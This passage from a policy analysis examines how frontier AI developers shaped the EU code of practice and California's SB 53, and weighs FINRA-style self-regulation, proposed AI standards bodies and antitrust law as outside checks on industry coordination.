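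The two accounts can both be accurate, because a thousand people can take part in a process while twenty have most of the useful conversations. Unequal access was partly built into the law. It also had a practical reason, since only developers could explain whether a proposed test would work on their systems. But that reason applies only to technical questions, and not to others such as which harms the code should include.

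The drafts provide some evidence of how much developers influenced the text. Large-scale discrimination was among the main systemic risks in the first draft but had become optional by the third, a change that campaigners blamed on industry. Harmful manipulation stayed on the main list, although the FMF had no work on it and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Meta then refused to sign. If developers had controlled the text, they would probably have removed manipulation too. Developers may have won the argument about discrimination, or the experts may have decided that other European laws covered it better.

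The final code, published in July 2025, also requires less public disclosure than companies had promised in Seoul, though those commitments made exceptions for safety and commercial secrets. Signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks but need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. The code is stronger in other ways. It expects signatories to report on each model before release and normally to involve independent evaluators. The Commission can fine developers that break the underlying law up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

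The FMF published its longer reports on frameworks and thresholds in June 2025, a month before the final code and well after the code's structure had settled. An earlier FMF brief came out in November 2024, the same month as the first draft, so the forum and the experts were probably drawing on the same company policies. The public record doesn't show that the FMF supplied particular wording. Its members could influence the wording more directly through the provider workshops.

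### What California kept and what it added

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based his next bill, SB 53, on these ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

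SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance, and how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". That last phrase is the clearest way for the FMF's work to gain legal weight, because a company could cite the forum's reports to show that its framework meets this part of the statute. The law does not specify who decides when a consensus exists.

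Lawmakers departed from the companies' policies in several ways. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. It must assess catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, and it can't retaliate against certain staff who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely followed SB 53 but shortened the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

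In one respect, SB 53 requires less than the companies had promised in Seoul. They had committed not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. SB 53 requires them to describe their thresholds but does not specify when they must stop development or release. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The 2026 White House accord reintroduced audits, but each company agrees on the terms with its own auditor.

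Making a company's own promises enforceable may also lead it to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to test a model every three months and another's to test "regularly". If both wait five months, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a penalty, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. SB 53 makes companies explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see a promise become weaker. A minimum standard in the law would deal with the problem directly, but legislators would have to decide what it should be.

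| Stage | Who wrote the text | The FMF's part | What the stage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023–24 | Each developer | None as a forum; members wrote the main policies | Thresholds and planned safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The companies, with the British and South Korean governments | No workstream on frameworks yet | A public promise by firms beyond the FMF |
| EU Code, July 2025 | 13 independent experts | A brief and later reports; members attended workshops | A regulator that can see the framework |
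| SB 53, September 2025 | California legislators, after advice from academics | Its guidance can count as industry consensus | Penalties, incident reports and whistleblower protection |

### What companies put in public comments

American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a binding rule, and they often request comments on other policies too. These comment periods are equivalent to Step 3 at ICH, when outsiders first see a draft. Scholars have worried that companies use them to flood regulators with technical material that nobody else can check.

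*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

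Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and associations make the legal case. If the FMF works the same way, studying only its members' comments would miss the better-documented part of the argument.

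More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their own figures contradict this. About 16 percent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Businesses did stand out in the share of their self-citations that were to papers not yet peer reviewed, which was 64 percent.

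These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with references in public comments, but they are weaker evidence about influence. A business can describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and an official may find that more useful than ten articles. The study also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and covered only cases where the government later responded. Most importantly, it did not measure whether any comment changed a policy. Earlier research on this is divided. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules, while one analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

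Companies may also cite little because they have better ways to influence officials. A developer that has briefed officials for months, as Hassabis did before he published his plan for a standards body, has less need to persuade them with citations. ICH's industry members are in a similar position by Step 3 because they have already helped write the draft.

### Washington in 2026

Federal policy has developed in a less orderly way than ICH's procedure or California's. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on early access to frontier models. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so it can take effect quickly, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly. The White House's planned order on a standards body stalled, which left the companies to write the first draft of any standards.

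Bills in Congress have taken some of their wording from the states, including the definition of catastrophic risk. California chose to count only single incidents, and that limit could become national law even if Congress never debates it separately. Recent drafts also cover self-improving AI, and the SAFE AI Act would give a regulator power over the pace of development, a power that none of the company frameworks offered.

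Whoever drafts first still has an advantage, because busy legislators tend to edit the text in front of them. Nguyen and colleagues made this argument about the standards body in July, when the White House was reviewing a single proposal. They wanted a research institution with defence experience, a civil society organisation, a benchmark developer and measurement scientists to work with companies and government on a fuller design, so that officials would have more than one to consider. This would lower the barriers to entry that Romer and Rosenthal identified as the source of the agenda setter's power.

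They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, since officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body. ICH opened its membership to regulators from other regions only 25 years after it was founded, when its members had already agreed on most of its guidelines. Countries that joined later could help revise those guidelines, but they had to start from text others had written.

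## Outside checks on industry bodies

Hassabis, Google and the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) all name the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. FINRA is an industry body under considerable outside control. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject or change FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. FINRA's record is still mixed, because many brokers with a history of misconduct stay in business. The AI bodies have adopted hardly any of these checks, although antitrust law limits what their members can agree to.

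### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress let brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision. The brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. A brokerage that left FINRA would generally have to stop selling securities to the public, whereas a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could go on selling its models.

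According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent tie to one.

FINRA needs SEC approval to put an ordinary rule into force. It files a proposal, which the SEC publishes, opens to public comment, and approves or rejects. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. That power should remove most of the agenda setter's advantage, but the SEC rarely uses it, as Thomas notes. FINRA also benefits when an overworked SEC delays, because since 2010 the law has treated a proposal as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline.

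FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, but not from outsiders. Members or staff who refuse risk a permanent ban from the industry. A broker or firm that loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from imposing its heaviest penalty, expulsion, on Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling relied on a constitutional doctrine that a private body can't exercise government power without government supervision. An AI body whose rules had legal force would face the same limit. SAFA, as planned, would avoid this limit only because no law would require anyone to obey its rules.

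### FINRA's record

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined the records of all American financial advisers registered with FINRA from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and an adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm with a worse record than their previous one.

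The measure includes customer complaints that ended in a settlement. Firms sometimes settle weak complaints to save legal costs, so the 7 percent probably includes some people who did nothing wrong. This matters less for the finding on repeat offenders, because a record full of baseless complaints would not predict future misconduct so well.

FINRA publishes these records in a free database called BrokerCheck, but brokers can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint. For many years this was easy, because customers who had settled and been paid had little reason to oppose the request, and arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob reported in 2021 that brokers who had succeeded in removing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average broker. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, these brokers should have behaved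 much like everyone else.

FINRA tightened the procedure in October 2023, about ten years after an association of investors' lawyers published figures on the problem. A broker who files a separate request must now win unanimous approval from three randomly chosen arbitrators. Brokers also face time limits, and state regulators receive notice and may take part.

Another reform let FINRA label high-risk firms "restricted" from 2022 and make them set aside money. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no firm in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault. The rule also lets a firm avoid the label by cutting staff once, and a few firms may have done this. That could explain some of the 13, though SLCG's list suggests it doesn't explain them all.

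Kahn also quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. For example, if proper supervision costs a firm $10 million a year, and without it the firm expects a $15 million fine every five years, the fines average only $3 million a year. A firm that cared only about money would pay them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors.

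None of this evidence compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and government agencies also fail. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff's fraud over 16 years without uncovering it. The studies support only the conclusion that compulsory membership, a public majority on the board and federal approval of rules did not keep repeat offenders out of the industry. FINRA's public records did let outsiders measure this failure, and no AI body publishes anything similar about its members.

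### What analysts asked of an AI version

In July 2026, several analysts published advice on how to build a FINRA for AI while the White House was considering its own version. Thomas, a former White House budget official, made the most detailed proposal. He would have the supervisor, not the industry body, decide who must join, because membership determines who pays and who votes. The membership threshold would at first be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which only a handful of models exceed.

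Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This would give outsiders a way to put a topic on the agenda. The industry body could still save the supervisor work and supply expertise, but it would have much less bargaining power because the supervisor could fall back on its own rule.

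Thomas's plan for the board is weaker. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, but each new independent would need majority support from both groups. With 10 industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes. He reasonably wants independents whom the industry respects, but the rule would also keep out people whom the industry merely dislikes. Nominees might moderate their views to win industry votes. Thomas also proposes staggered terms longer than four years, but these would protect governors only after they had joined.

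Thomas argues that members will want the body to scrutinise their rivals, which gives it a reason to enforce its rules. That may work better among thousands of brokerages than among six or seven AI developers, since a small group can more easily come to an understanding not to complain about each other. If FINRA expels one brokerage, customers still have thousands of others, but excluding one leading AI developer could disrupt a large part of the economy. A supervisor would therefore hesitate to exclude a leading developer, and the developer would know that.

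For funding, he proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to stop paying. This is probably his best idea, although Google and some other developers also supply computing power and would resist a high rate.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that a majority of public governors is enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which the interests of the public members shift over time until the board no longer focuses on the public. They compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They therefore want funding from outside the industry for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

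Nguyen and colleagues also raise a problem that FINRA has never had. A finding that a model can help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. They propose that the body publish unclassified ratings, give the lab its confidential results and classify the most dangerous details. They want these rules set before the first such finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a set limit. They also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and to admit that its early evaluations justify only provisional confidence.

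Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) had already proposed a federally supervised regulator for frontier AI, with independent and industry directors and an ultimate government veto. The regulator could base some of its rules on FMF guidelines, which would give the forum's text legal force. It would start with annual audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks. Auditors would read a standard set of documents, let the company respond to their findings with a plan of correction, and then send the final report to the regulator in confidence.

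Confidentiality is sensible for unfixed security flaws. For everything else, it would prevent outsiders from studying companies' records the way Egan and Honigsberg studied brokers'. Auditors commonly let companies correct problems before the final report, but the original finding should remain in the report. Otherwise a company could repeat the same failure every year and still have a clean record, much as brokers did after removing complaints.

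The benchmarks in Google's plan would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not harmful manipulation, which Google's own safety framework does cover. Google would leave the social harms of chatbots mostly to existing law. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem, as well as recommending rules.

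Kahn quotes two critics who reject the whole approach. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner thinks self-regulation "is not viable" because it necessarily creates conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, calls Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". Their objections apply more strongly to SAFA as the labs now plan it than to FINRA, since Hassabis and Google had both included federal oversight in their proposals.

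### The AI bodies on eight tests

The table scores the four AI arrangements, with FINRA for comparison. "Unknown" means no public document or press report settles the question.

| Test | FINRA | FMF | SAFA plan | Hassabis proposal | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval of rules | Yes, by the SEC | No | No | Probably, through federal oversight | No |
| Outside nomination of topics | Partly; the SEC can add rules | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
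| Published conflicts of interest | Partly; governors count as public or industry | Partly; board members' employers only | Unknown | Unknown | No rule |
| Open comment | Yes, through the SEC | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown | None before signing |
| Published dissent | Partly; comment letters are public | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes, from members and their staff | No | Unknown | None at first; later, a model must pass tests before US release | No |
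| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None with legal force | Unknown | None at first; later, loss of the US market | None |
| Funding not controlled by those assessed | Partly; members pay, but must | No | Unknown | Unknown; mostly industry money | No; each firm pays its own auditor |

Seven of the answers for SAFA are unknown, and the only definite one is no. The labs could turn most of the unknowns into a yes. Without any law, they could let outsiders nominate topics, publish advisers' ties, invite comments and record disagreement. They could also sign contracts that required each member to supply evidence, pay for several years and accept fines. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can negotiate its terms first, so SAFA would need a law to reach a developer that refused to join.

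The FMF announced more outside involvement than its board now has. In 2023 the founders promised to create an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months, while the companies would set the charter, governance and funding, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, added that the founders would consult civil society and governments on the design. It is unclear whether the advisory board ever met. The FMF is governed by six company representatives, who are not the advisory board the founders described.

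The accord is also more of a forum than its four commitments suggest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually. These meetings could matter more than the audits, because any later law might start from what the meetings produce. The companies have not announced who else may attend, how they choose subjects or whether they will publish minutes.

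The accord gives no company the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Desai adds that a firm that helped design a developer's controls could also audit them, because the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest. She proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before starting work and state in their reports which safeguards they did not examine.

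### Antitrust law as a further check

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on unreasonable restraints of trade, and private parties who win a case can recover three times their losses. The law applies to an industry forum whether or not the forum has a supervisor.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case is difficult because the subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than evidence that rivals acted alike. They also have to show what they lost.

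A signed agreement to stop at a common capability limit, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November, would be easier to challenge on antitrust grounds, and a safety purpose might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, holding that an association could not justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

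Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Sharing a test method or a warning about a vulnerability, as the FMF's members do, doesn't restrict any company's output. A coordinated slowdown would restrict output directly, so the companies need a waiver much more for that.

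In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a good precedent in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

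Antitrust law has also protected outsiders from manipulation of a standards body. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that holds electrical wires, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could not claim antitrust immunity just because governments used the code. A developer of open models could try a similar claim if SAFA's founders wrote a rule to keep its models off the market.

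Antitrust law can also apply when companies agree to do too little. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car manufacturers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Proving such an agreement is hard, and most gaps in a forum's agenda involve no agreement. A person harmed by a manipulative chatbot would have no antitrust claim merely because the FMF had never studied manipulation.

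Industry bodies under outside supervision often have some protection from antitrust liability. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable under antitrust law for cutting off a dealer's connections without explanation, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. Where the SEC does supervise a practice closely, courts have generally shielded it from antitrust claims. By going ahead with SAFA without federal oversight, the labs may therefore have given up some legal protection as well as a check on their rules.

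Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination as part of a law that also establishes a supervisor. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national emergencies and defence supply. Antitrust officials attend the meetings at which companies draft such an agreement. The government announces the meetings in advance and keeps a transcript, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. If AI companies used it, officials would attend and record the meetings while the first standards were still being drafted.
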